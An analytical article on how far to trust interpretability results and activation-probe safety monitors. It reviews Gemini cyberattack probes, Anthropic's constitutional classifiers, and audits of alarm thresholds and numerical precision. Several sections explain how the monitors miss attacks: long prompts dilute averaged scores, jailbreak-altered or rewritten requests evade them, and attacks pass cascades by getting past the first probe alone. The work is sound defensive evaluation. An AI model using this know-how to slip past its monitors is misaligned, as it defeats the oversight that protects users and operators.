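- When the latest version came out. The authors may have corrected a number or narrowed a claim.
- When the newest model in the tests came out.
- When the newest rival method came out. A 2026 paper whose newest rival dates from 2024 shows only that the method beats what existed in 2024.

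The next step is to search in four places:

1. Papers that cite the original, which Google Scholar and similar services list. This is how a reader of AxBench would find the 2026 rebuttal.
2. The benchmark's code repository, where developers record new metrics and corrected errors.
3. Later work by the same authors. Subhash and Josh's favourable post on SAE probes now opens with a note that withdraws its conclusion, but an old summary of the post won't mention this.
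4. The method's name together with "replication" or "fails". These words miss a lot. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and *Current activation oracles are hard to use* are all critical papers, and none has either word in its title. It helps to add "baseline", "useful" and "sanity check".

The fourth search is biased, since people have complained about almost every popular method. The citing papers from the first search help correct this bias because they include successes.

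The reader then writes down a conclusion with its date. For AxBench's claims about steering, it might run:

> As of 7 October 2026, prompting has beaten SAEs in two studies, one from January 2025 and a re-test from May 2026. The large gap between SAEs and LoRA is in doubt because it nearly disappeared in the re-test, although the re-test used different concepts. Both studies used only Gemma 2 models, and Google has since released Gemma 3 and Gemma 4.

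If the searches find nothing, the note should say that nobody seems to have re-tested the claim, which is much weaker evidence than a successful re-test.

### Different versions of one paper

Authors can replace a preprint without changing its web address, so two people who cite the same paper may have read different claims. In the first version of their SAE preprint, from February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues wrote that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data while explaining 71% of the variance. In the current abstract, they limit this claim to three of four architectures, which recovered 7–9%. The main text originally covered two architectures on this data but now covers four, including TopK, which recovered far more of the features than the others.

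This narrows a broad claim about SAEs to particular types of SAE. It also weakens an argument in the first version, where the team reasoned that more realistic data was unlikely to help because existing architectures already failed on simple data. TopK succeeded in the simplest test, so the argument no longer covers every architecture.

A paper's title can change too. Korznikov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues' study under its old title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The newer title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, shifts the emphasis from what SAEs can do to the limits of the metrics. A search for only one title could miss papers that cite the study under the other.

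The June 2026 activation oracle paper has two abstracts, which differ on whether feeding in more layers helps. In the preprint's abstract, Bauer and colleagues list this as one of four improvements to the training recipe. In the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, they instead present two principles, that the training data should use text written by the model under study and that it should discourage text inversion. They report separately, as a preliminary negative result, that feeding in more layers reduced the training loss but did not substantially improve results on the later evaluations.

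The two abstracts also describe the overall gains differently. The preprint's reports "marginal" capability improvements and substantial improvements in quality of life, while the ICML version reports "modest but significant" improvements on hallucination and vagueness. These descriptions are roughly compatible, but somebody deciding whether to feed in several layers would draw opposite conclusions from the two abstracts. The ICML abstract has no date, so it isn't safe to treat either as a correction of the other. The measured scores in the full paper are a better guide, and anyone who cites the result should state which version they read.

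### Benchmark scores need a version

A benchmark can change while its name stays the same. SAEBench came out in beta in December 2024 and reached version 1.0 in March 2025. An update to the original announcement, Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024), reports that further evaluations "qualitatively alter" some of the earlier findings. The December text remains below the update for comparison, so a reader who skips the update could quote a finding that SAEBench's developers no longer hold.

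The *SAEBench* paper (2025) has also gone through at least four versions. It describes eight evaluations and covers over 200 SAEs. Chanin notes that the developers added the sae-probes metric, which did best in his audit, after publication. A paper that reports "all SAEBench metrics" may therefore omit it.

The addition also made the phrase "sparse probing on SAEBench" ambiguous. Chanin ran both versions on the same public SAE:

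| Latents used by the probe | Original sparse probing | sae-probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.722 | 0.763 |
| 5 | 0.852 | 0.800 |

With five latents, the two scores differ by 0.052, several times the minimum reliable difference for either metric (0.012 and 0.008). With one latent, the order reverses. If one paper reports 0.85 and another 0.80, both scores could come from the same SAE, and no fixed correction would convert one into the other.

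Software versions can also matter. According to the project's package page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the main code will keep changing as the libraries it depends on change. The developers therefore keep a separate branch, "stable_paper_version", which pins the version of every library and reproduces the paper's results. *sae-probes* is also available as its own package, with its own version numbers (0.4.0 in one release). The scores may not change much between versions, since Chanin could reproduce most of the published ones, but a reader can check this only if the paper names the release, the metric and the number of latents. A leaderboard may change without any new paper, so the reader should also note the date they viewed it.

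### Which kind of "out of date"

A claim can age in several ways, and they don't all make it false.

| What has happened since | Status of the old claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A re-test agreed with it | It still holds for what both studies tested | Prompting steers better than SAEs |
| Somebody published a better method or recipe | The old score stands, but the method is no longer the best | The December 2025 activation oracles |
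| Somebody found a fault in the metric | It has lost its support, but could still be true | An SAE that ranks first on SCR |
| Developers released newer models | It holds for the old models and is untested on the new ones | A steering result on Gemma 2 |

In the third case, Chanin's audit gives good reasons to ignore an SAE's high SCR score, but it isn't evidence that the SAE is bad. If the SAE is public, anyone can score it again with a more reliable metric.

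The fourth case is the most common, because new models come out so often. In an analysis published in July 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined results from over 50 benchmarks into a single capability index and counted the days from each leading model's release until a higher-scoring model came out. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for longer than 98 days.

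At that rate, roughly ten models would have led in the 16 months between AxBench and its rebuttal. This count is somewhat high because Epoch AI counts any increase in the index as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Under a stricter rule, several of the leads would be moderately longer.

An interpretability result can stay current for longer than seven weeks. Most of the leading models are closed, so methods that need activations usually run on open models, which have their own release schedule. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and Gemma 4 about a year later, in April 2026. Researchers also benefit from staying with Gemma 2, since they can use the same public SAEs as earlier studies and compare results directly.

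The drawback is that the tested models are far behind the leading ones. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scores 131 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 129 of GPT-4o from November 2024. The leader in June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161. Gemma 2 2B, which many SAE studies use, is a generation older than Gemma 3 and less than a tenth the size of the 27-billion-parameter version. How much this gap matters depends on the claim. It probably matters little for a finding that a benchmark metric is noisy, but it might matter for a finding that an oracle can't detect what a model is hiding, because a more capable model could represent its plans differently.

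### What the record leaves out

The procedure can find only published work. Two 2026 surveys suggest that published papers report many new methods and successes but relatively few comparisons and failures.

The larger survey covers genomics, where researchers use interpretability methods to find out which parts of a DNA sequence influence a model's prediction. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, searched the abstracts in a large publication database for terms from interpretability, genomics and machine learning, and found 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025. A language model then read the full text of each paper and recorded the interpretability methods, how they were validated, how many successes the paper reported, and whether it reported failures. One author checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with the model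 98% of the time.

In 86% of the papers, researchers used a single interpretability method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate the results, and 2.81% did laboratory experiments. Most reported only one to three successes and typically didn't disclose whether they had looked at other cases.

The 86% may be too high as a measure of interpretability research. The search terms included "attention mechanism", which often just describes a model's architecture, and the percentages were calculated from all 3,575 search results. Some of these papers may have made no serious attempt at interpretation.

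Zhou, Huang and Li also tested how misleading a few successes can be. They applied five interpretability methods to three genomic models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA, and compared the results with known binding sites. On one model, all five methods did reasonably well for the protein CTCF, with a median overlap above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For two other proteins, SP1 and TBP, the overlap was close to zero for the vast majority of sequences. A paper with three good examples would look much the same in either case, because even if a method succeeds on only 5% of 200 sequences, there are still ten successes to choose from.

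The second survey covers methods closer to those used on language models. Moshkovitz and colleagues searched abstracts from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024 by keyword. They then used a language model to keep only papers mainly about explainability and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the remaining 617. According to the model's answers, 77% proposed a new method, 11% contained a formal definition of their objective, and 11% included a user study. The largest topic, at 31%, was concept-based explanation, which includes SAEs.

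The team checked only 25 of the model's roughly 12,000 answers against their own and agreed with 22, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. An error rate of 12% wouldn't change the conclusion that most papers propose methods, but it could seriously distort the low percentages. For example, if the model wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of papers without a user study, the reported share of papers with one would be 12% even if the true share were zero.

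A paper can propose a method and also re-test an old one, so the 77% doesn't show how rare re-tests are. It suggests that researchers at these conferences put most of their effort into new methods. If few people try to reproduce a result, the lack of published failures to reproduce it is weak evidence that the result is right.

Publications could also leave out successes, for example if companies use a method profitably and never write about it. *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026), a personal account by one of the team, explains that the team ran a second survey partly to test this possibility. They asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. About 76% found the methods at least moderately helpful, but 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge. People who had found explanations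 useful may also have been more likely to take part. The survey therefore gives some reason to think that useful work goes unpublished, but little reason to think that this work includes better evidence than published work does.

Citation counts can also mislead, because a method can attract many users and citations by being easy to implement and already popular. When asked why they had chosen a method, 53% of the practitioners mentioned ease of implementation or good documentation, 47% popularity, and only 29% rigorous research backing.

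## Tests on production-like data before deployment

A company has to test a probe on data that resembles its own users' prompts, because it can't infer from published scores how well the probe will work on them. The January 2026 study by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind is a detailed public example of how to do this.

Their probes detect whether a prompt to Gemini asks for help with a cyberattack, using activations from a single layer halfway through the model. They don't classify Gemini's answer. The task is hard because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. A student asking how a famous data breach happened may use much the same words as somebody planning one.

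### A test set built from expected shifts

The training set had only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The team then listed the ways real traffic would probably differ from these examples and built test data for each.

| Expected difference | Test data |
|---|---|
| Product and topic | Coding prompts from a different Google product |
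| Harmless lookalikes | Legitimate security questions, labelled by experts |
| Length | Short requests placed before, after or between public code repositories |
| Several turns | Artificial conversations that slowly become malicious, and similar ones that never do |
| Deliberate evasion | Attacks altered with known jailbreaks, or rewritten by a language model |

The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The ordinary short prompts in the test set were all coding prompts, while those in the validation set included none. A cyberattack detector is especially likely to mistake coding prompts for attacks, and neither the probe's weights nor its threshold could be tuned on them in advance.

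Of the 2,147 long attacks that the team generated, 1,711 were built on requests that also appeared in the training data, so the team removed them. That left 436, of which the test probably used 231, because almost all the published error rates for long attacks are whole multiples of 1/231. By the same reasoning, the test included only about 61 harmless conversations with several turns, so one false alarm changes their false-alarm rate by 1.6 percentage points.

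The harmless examples in this test are closer to production than the harmful ones, because much of the harmless traffic came from real users, while the attacks came from experts, language models and automatic editing. The test can therefore reveal problems caused by the shifts the team expected, but real attackers may attack in ways it did not expect.

### The weighted error and the threshold

Each classifier ends up with nine error rates, which the team combines into one:

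$$E = \frac{5\,\overline{M} + 2\,\overline{F}_{\text{lookalike}} + 50\,\overline{F}_{\text{ordinary}}}{57}$$

Here $\overline{M}$ is the average share of attacks missed over the five attack datasets. The other two terms are the average shares of harmless prompts flagged, one over the two lookalike datasets and one over the two ordinary ones. (The paper's formula appears to sum over single datasets, but averaging within each group first reproduces its published errors.) For each probe, the team chose the threshold with the lowest $E$ on validation data and kept it for the test.

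The large weight on ordinary traffic reflects how rare attacks are among real prompts. But it also makes a one-percentage-point increase in the false-alarm rate on ordinary long prompts raise $E$ as much as a 25-point increase in the share of long attacks missed. A detector can therefore have a low $E$ while missing nearly all attacks of one kind.

The team first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many. Under the old weights, a standard attention probe had a weighted error of 0.94%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro used as a classifier, even though the probe missed 92% of the long attacks. Because a weighted error can be low even when a probe misses most attacks of one kind, it is important to read the separate error rates too.

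### Why averaging fails on long prompts

With the final weights, the attention probe missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones. A linear probe that averages its token scores missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. A team that tested only on short prompts could have deployed either probe without noticing that it missed most long attacks.

Both probes fail because they average over the whole prompt. The attention probe's average is a weighted one, based on two numbers that it computes for each token $j$, a score $v_j$ and a relevance $s_j$:

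$$A = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a prompt contains ten consecutive harmful tokens, each with a score of 5 and a relevance of 4, and every other token has a score of −1 and a relevance of 0. The probe flags any score above zero.

| Tokens in the prompt | Plain average | Attention | Highest single token | Highest average of ten neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.00 | 4.89 | 5 | 5 |
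| 1,000 | −0.94 | 1.13 | 5 | 5 |
| 100,000 | −1.00 | −0.97 | 5 | 5 |

Attention gives each harmful token about 55 times the weight of a harmless one. That is enough at 1,000 tokens, but at 100,000 there are so many harmless tokens that their total weight is greater. A lower threshold for long prompts might help a little, but the attack would score −0.97, very close to the −1 of a completely harmless prompt.

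Taking the highest token score solves the dilution problem but makes false positives more likely on long prompts. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. Averaging scores over a short window before taking the maximum reduces this risk. For example, one token scoring 6 among nine scoring −1 gives a window average of −0.3, which isn't enough to flag the prompt.

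The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments works roughly like this. It computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten tokens and takes the highest. A related variant, MultiMax, instead takes the maximum over tokens separately for each attention head, the probe's parallel sets of scores and relevances. The results follow the pattern of the example fairly closely:

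| Classifier | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Linear, with a moving average | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 14.15% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Attention, scored with MultiMax | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% | 3.94% | 21.93% |
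| Windowed attention (selected) | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Windowed attention, scored with MultiMax | 1.85% | 8.12% | 1.73% | 22.97% | 2.50% |
| Best design from automated search | 1.72% | 9.74% | 4.76% | 27.61% | 2.53% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 33.87% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

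The attention probe scored with MultiMax caught every long attack, but it also flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts, a false positive rate that would make it useless in a product. No classifier was best on every dataset.

### New architectures or longer training data

A simpler remedy, training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts, worked and gave the lowest weighted error of any probe in the study. The new architectures did not beat it, but they came close without seeing long prompts in training.

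Their advantage is that they avoid the cost of training on long prompts. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit into an accelerator's memory all at once, so the team had to keep moving data in and out, and training cost 22 times as much. That might be fine as a one-time expense, but it is harder to justify if the company retrains for every new version of the model. Training on long prompts also makes them a familiar kind of data, so the company needs to test the probe on some other unfamiliar kind to find out how it generalises.

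The team automatically searched about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The winning probe was trained on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but the search chose designs partly by their scores on long prompts. Its 4.76% miss rate on long attacks is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than the selected probe's 3.03%. The team also thinks part of the search's early progress came from lucky random seeds.

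### Seeds and the bootstrap comparison

The team trained each probe design with 100 seeds, picked the seed with the lowest validation error, and reported its test error. This lowered test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with the median seed, though the typical reduction was only 0.3 points. Architecture mattered much more. With median seeds, the plain-average linear probe had an error of 6.4%, while the best architecture had an error of 2.5%.

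To find out whether another 100 seeds would give the same ranking, they used a bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 seeds of design A at random from the 100 already trained, allowing repeats, and do the same for design B.
2. In each draw, pick the seed with the lowest validation error.
3. Check which of the two picks has the lower test error.
4. Repeat many times and count how often A wins.

The selected probe beat both linear probes in every repetition and the standard attention probe in more than 99.6% of them. It beat the design from automated search 51% of the time and its own MultiMax variant 48% of the time, as would be expected if the designs were equally good. The study therefore shows that a group of designs outperforms the older ones, but not which design in that group is best.

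The text slightly overstates the results when it reports that all the top designs significantly outperform all the baselines. The bootstrap frequency reported for the MultiMax variant against the standard attention probe is only "above 0.91", short of the usual 95%. The bootstrap also resamples seeds but not test prompts, so it can't show whether the ranking would hold on a new set of 231 long attacks.

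The linear baselines may have been weaker than necessary. In a separate test on public datasets, the team's linear probe had a median AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.95 for the logistic regression from Kantamneni and colleagues' study. The team attributes the gap to training settings chosen for larger probes. Those settings may also have hurt the linear probes on cyberattacks, but they can't easily explain why misses increased from 14% to 99% when the prompts got longer.

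The ranking of probes depends heavily on the shift between training and test data. The standard attention probe missed most of the long attacks, but it matched the best designs on the public datasets, where training and test data were of the same kind.

### Do the probes beat language models?

In the paper's table, the windowed attention probe with MultiMax scoring has a weighted error of 2.50%. That is better than the smallest language model, Flash-Lite (3.71%), but worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%). These results contradict the paper's statement that the probe outperforms all the language models.

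The sentence may be left over from the earlier weighting, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1. Under that weighting, two closely related probes scored 0.87% and 0.88%, beating the best language model's 0.94%. But the sentence wasn't quite right then either, because the probe named in the text scored 0.95%.

This comparison is sensitive to the weights partly because a probe has an adjustable threshold. When the team changed the weights, they could choose a new threshold for each probe, but the language models only answered yes or no, so their error rates stayed the same. The team tried nine different prompts for the language models, but these mostly traded false alarms against missed attacks, and none was better than the original prompt on both.

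The differences are also small relative to the noise. By the team's formula and the apparent size of the test set, Flash's error is uncertain by about a third of a percentage point in either direction. The error bars for probes measure only how much the result would change with another 100 seeds. They leave out the noise from the limited number of test prompts, so they are probably too narrow for a comparison with language models.

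The evidence supports the more modest claim that the best probes are roughly as accurate as prompted Gemini 2.5 models on this data, at a tiny fraction of the cost. However, the selected probe missed half as many long attacks as Flash did but twice as many rewritten ones. In the discussion of the forum post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one of the Gemini study's authors recommends using a language model for most classification, but says probes can be better in some cases, such as when efficiency matters.

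### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A company can combine a probe and a language model in a cascade. The probe scores every prompt, accepts those below a threshold $t_0$, flags those above a higher threshold $t_1$, and passes the uncertain ones in between to the language model.

Kramár and colleagues find good thresholds by starting with the language model handling everything. They then consider letting the probe decide the $k$ lowest-scoring prompts, which changes the total error by

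$$L(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(\ell_i^{\text{probe}} - \ell_i^{\text{LM}}\right)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the weighted loss on prompt $i$. A similar sum covers the highest-scoring prompts. Since the two ends don't affect each other, the algorithm can extend whichever end adds less error for each language-model call saved. Some terms are negative, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. This is how a cascade can be more accurate than the language model alone, and why the error starts to rise again if the probe passes on too many prompts.

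The language model accounts for almost all of a cascade's compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, estimates that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter language model used as a classifier takes about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. A cascade in which the probe passes 8% of prompts to the language model therefore uses about 8% of the compute needed to run the language model on every prompt.

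Kramár and colleagues report that figure of 8% for their best combination of the selected probe and Flash, although an appendix gives about 3% for the same combination. If the 8% of prompts passed to Flash were chosen at random, the error would fall only from 2.64% to about 2.59%. Any larger gain has to come from passing on prompts where the probe is likely to be wrong.

They report that adding the probe gave better results than using either Gemini 2.5 Pro or Flash-Lite alone, and that the probe worked better with Flash than with Pro at every cost. However, most of the error bars overlap, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking. They also drew the cost curves by varying the thresholds on the test data. This favours the cascade, though probably only slightly, because there were so few thresholds to choose.

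### Inputs designed to evade detection

All of these classifiers can still be deliberately evaded. Every classifier with a tolerable false-alarm rate missed at least 2% of the attacks altered with publicly known jailbreaks and at least a fifth of the attacks rewritten by a language model. The team suspects that wrong labels account for some of the errors.

Rewriting could also have made some requests harmless, so that letting them through was correct. The team therefore counted a rewritten attack as successful only if another language model judged Gemini's answer at least as harmful as the answer a version without safety training gave to the original request. The miss rates are for single attempts, and a real attacker can try again.

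The team says its findings informed the deployment of probes in Gemini products. But all the paper's results come from stored datasets, so they can't show how the deployed probes behave on live traffic or against attackers who keep adapting.

### Anthropic's tests with live traffic and human attackers

Anthropic has published evidence of both kinds for the system in Cunningham and colleagues' study. The system is meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe on all of Claude's layers scores each conversation, including the answer as Claude writes it. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from a small Claude model, also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. As in the Gemini cascade, conversations that the probe scores low get no second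 check, so an attack can get past the system by evading the probe alone.

Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole conversation. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless sentences and only one may turn harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the loss at position $t$ by

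$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ was 1. A position with a score of −4 then counts about 3,000 times less than one with a score of 4, and the probe can call the opening harmless at almost no penalty. Using only the averaging or only the weighting worked less well than using both.

In 2025, Anthropic described cheaper classifiers of this kind on its Alignment Science Blog and warned against taking their results at face value before adaptive red-teaming, in which people attack the system and adjust to its responses. The 2026 study includes both adaptive red-teaming and a shadow deployment, in which a system runs on live traffic and records what it would have refused, but doesn't refuse anything. The table compares the new system with three earlier ones. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed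 answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One large classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

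The reduction in cost is the best-supported result, and it fits two other figures. The first version of the system, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and 3.5% of that is 0.8%. Anthropic's post announcing the new system, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, gives about 1%.

The refusal rate comes from traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. The probe passed on about 5.5% of this traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the cases passed on. Some of those refusals may have been correct responses to real attacks, so the system would have wrongly refused at most 0.05% of traffic.

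Cunningham and colleagues describe their new system's refusal rate as dramatically lower than the previous generation's, but this is true only in comparison with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. That figure is an increase of about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Their own rebuilt version of the older system had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and two of the systems without a probe refused less often than the new one. The probe saves a lot of compute, but the table contains no evidence that it reduces refusals.

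The claim that the new system is also the most robust has weak support. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability and no attack that worked on all eight questions. But if it were as vulnerable as the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing at most one. The difference between the new system and the two-stage cascade is even weaker evidence. The conditions also differed, since the systems protected different Claude models and Anthropic changed half of the questions and the rewards between campaigns.

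Paid red-teaming can also miss attacks that more skilled people would find. No participant in the programme found a universal attack on the two-stage cascade, but outside experts later found one using automated tools and substantial effort.

The Anthropic study analyzed probe designs using about 7,000 attack conversations from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. Splitting by person is a good precaution because one attacker's attempts tend to resemble each other. However, the study cut this data off at 20,000 tokens, and the Gemini probes failed on prompts many times longer than that. The study also doesn't report separate results for long conversations.

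## Thresholds, serving conditions and model updates

Anthropic's system would have refused 0.05% of live traffic. Even that rate may be too high if attacks are rare enough. A test set can't be used to estimate how rare they are, because researchers include a much larger share of attacks in it than real traffic contains.

### How many alarms are real

Assume that one request in 100,000 is an attack. A detector flags 0.7% of harmless requests and misses 8.58% of attacks, the rates that Gemini 2.5 Flash had on ordinary long prompts and short attacks in Kramár and colleagues' test. Ten million requests then include 100 attacks, and the detector produces

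$$100 \times (1 - 0.0858) \approx 91 \text{ true alarms}, \qquad 9{,}999{,}900 \times 0.007 \approx 70{,}000 \text{ false ones}$$

Only about one alarm in 770 is for a real attack. At two minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend more than 2,300 hours finding 91 attacks. The detector's accuracy is still 99.3%, and a detector that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99.999%.

The assumed attack rate matters as much as the error rates. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, about 12% of the alarms would be real. If only one in 100,000 were an attack, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009% for half of the alarms to be real. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would take around 330,000 harmless test requests without a false alarm.

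A company can raise the threshold, add a second stage that checks each alarm, or do both. Suppose a stricter threshold flags 0.05% of harmless requests and misses 30% of attacks. Suppose also that the second stage, perhaps a language model, confirms 90% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms. With these invented rates, the results are:

| Arrangement | Attacks reported | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
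|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 91 | 70,000 | 0.13% |
| Stricter threshold | 70 | 5,000 | 1.4% |
| Original detector and second stage | 82 | 700 | 10.5% |
| Stricter threshold and second stage | 63 | 50 | 56% |

The last arrangement looks workable, but it misses 37 of the 100 attacks. The estimate is also optimistic, because a second stage would probably flag more than 1% of the harmless requests that exceed a strict threshold, since those are the ones that look most like attacks.

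An error rate should also specify whether it applies per token, per message or per session. If the 0.7% applies to each message and a session has 20 messages with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless session is $1 - 0.993^{20} \approx 13\%$. The chance stays at 0.7% if a false alarm on one message always means a false alarm on every message in that session. A probe that raises an alarm on any single token must have a false-alarm rate of about seven in a million per token to stay at 0.7% on 1,000-token messages. A company that ends a session at the first alarm should measure the rate per session, since that is what its users experience.

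### An audit of alarms for agents

The unit is central to an audit of activation monitors for agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks with tools. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that a claim about an alarm is incomplete until it fixes eight things:

- the target, meaning the event the alarm should detect or predict
- what a rival without access to activations can observe at that moment
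- which related items must stay together when researchers split the data, such as repeated attempts at one task
- when the monitor reads the activations
- the unit that counts as one alarm
- the rival method
- the data and rule that set the threshold
- the cost of running the monitor, reviewing alarms and interrupting work

Gao applied this to four settings. In each, one monitor used only observable information and another also used activations. The table shows the share of target events each monitor detected at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%.

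| Target | AUC with activations | Detected without activations | Detected with activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 37.8% | 64.2% |
| Refusals by Llama 3.2 3B | 0.935 | 61.3% | 71.9% |
| Agent obeys a planted instruction | 0.799 | 2 of 38 | 1 of 38 |
| Browser agent fails its task | 0.871 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

Activations clearly helped in the first two settings. The largest gain, on high-stakes requests, was over the weakest baseline, a word-based classifier. In the other settings, the baseline also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. Gao points out that activations are computed from the model's input, so they can't contain information that the full input lacks. Their practical advantage is that they may make the information easier to extract or reduce the compute needed to extract it.

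For the planted instructions, Gao ran an agent based on Qwen2.5 7B ten times per case and counted a case as a false alarm if any harmless attempt triggered an alarm. A 5% false positive rate per attempt could become 40.1% per case if the attempts were independent. One secondary monitor had an AUC of 0.92 on single attempts but detected none of the 38 cases at the 5% threshold.

To set a threshold, Gao took the highest score from each harmless calibration case and sorted these scores. With 100 cases, setting the threshold at the fifth-highest score gives 95% confidence that the false positive rate on similar new cases is below 10%. But on the test cases, these thresholds flagged 18.7% to 20.0% of harmless cases. If the calibration and test cases came from the same population, the activation monitor's excess would have a probability of about 0.2%, so the populations probably differed. The monitor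 without activations also flagged 20.0% of harmless cases, which suggests that the failure came from the shift in the cases rather than the use of activations.

Even without a shift, setting a threshold for a 5% false positive rate requires at least 59 independent harmless cases, for the same reason that ruling out a 5% failure rate requires 59 models. A 10% rate requires 29. The browser setting had 23, so Gao's procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting a false positive rate of zero would have been misleading.

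The planted-instruction test fell two cases short of the 40 Gao had required in advance, and both agent tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. Counting ten attempts as one case makes sense only for systems that retry tasks. The audit is good evidence that a high AUC can't replace a test at the chosen threshold, but it doesn't show how often monitors fail in practice.

### Batch size and numerical precision

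A probe can also classify the same request differently depending on how the company runs the model. Chips round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Chips also process several requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of additions. The number format matters too, since 16-bit formats round more coarsely than 32-bit ones.

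In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect with 768 probes on three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified film reviews by sentiment or detected spam. Khatri trained each probe under one configuration, then tested it with batches of 4, 8 and 16 in up to three number formats. The last two columns separate cases by whether the model generated the same tokens in both runs.

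| Where the probe reads | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Verdicts changed | Same tokens | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.04 | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.18 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 20th generated token | 0.31 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Accuracy understated the changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine because errors in one direction cancel errors in the other. An invented example shows how this can hide every change:

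| Request | Truth | Verdict in a batch of 4 | Verdict in a batch of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack | Flag | **Pass** |
| 2 | Attack | Pass | **Flag** |
| 3 | Attack | Flag | Flag |
| 4 | Harmless | Flag | **Pass** |
| 5 | Harmless | Pass | **Flag** |
| 6 | Harmless | Pass | Pass |

Both runs classify four of the six requests correctly, with one missed attack and one false alarm each, but their verdicts differ on four requests.

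Most of the changes in the probe's verdicts in Khatri's study occurred because the model generated different text, not directly because of rounding. When two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny numerical difference can determine which one the model generates. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size made the two runs diverge by the 20th token in 25% of cases. With 32-bit numbers, changing only the batch size changed none of 201,960 verdicts.

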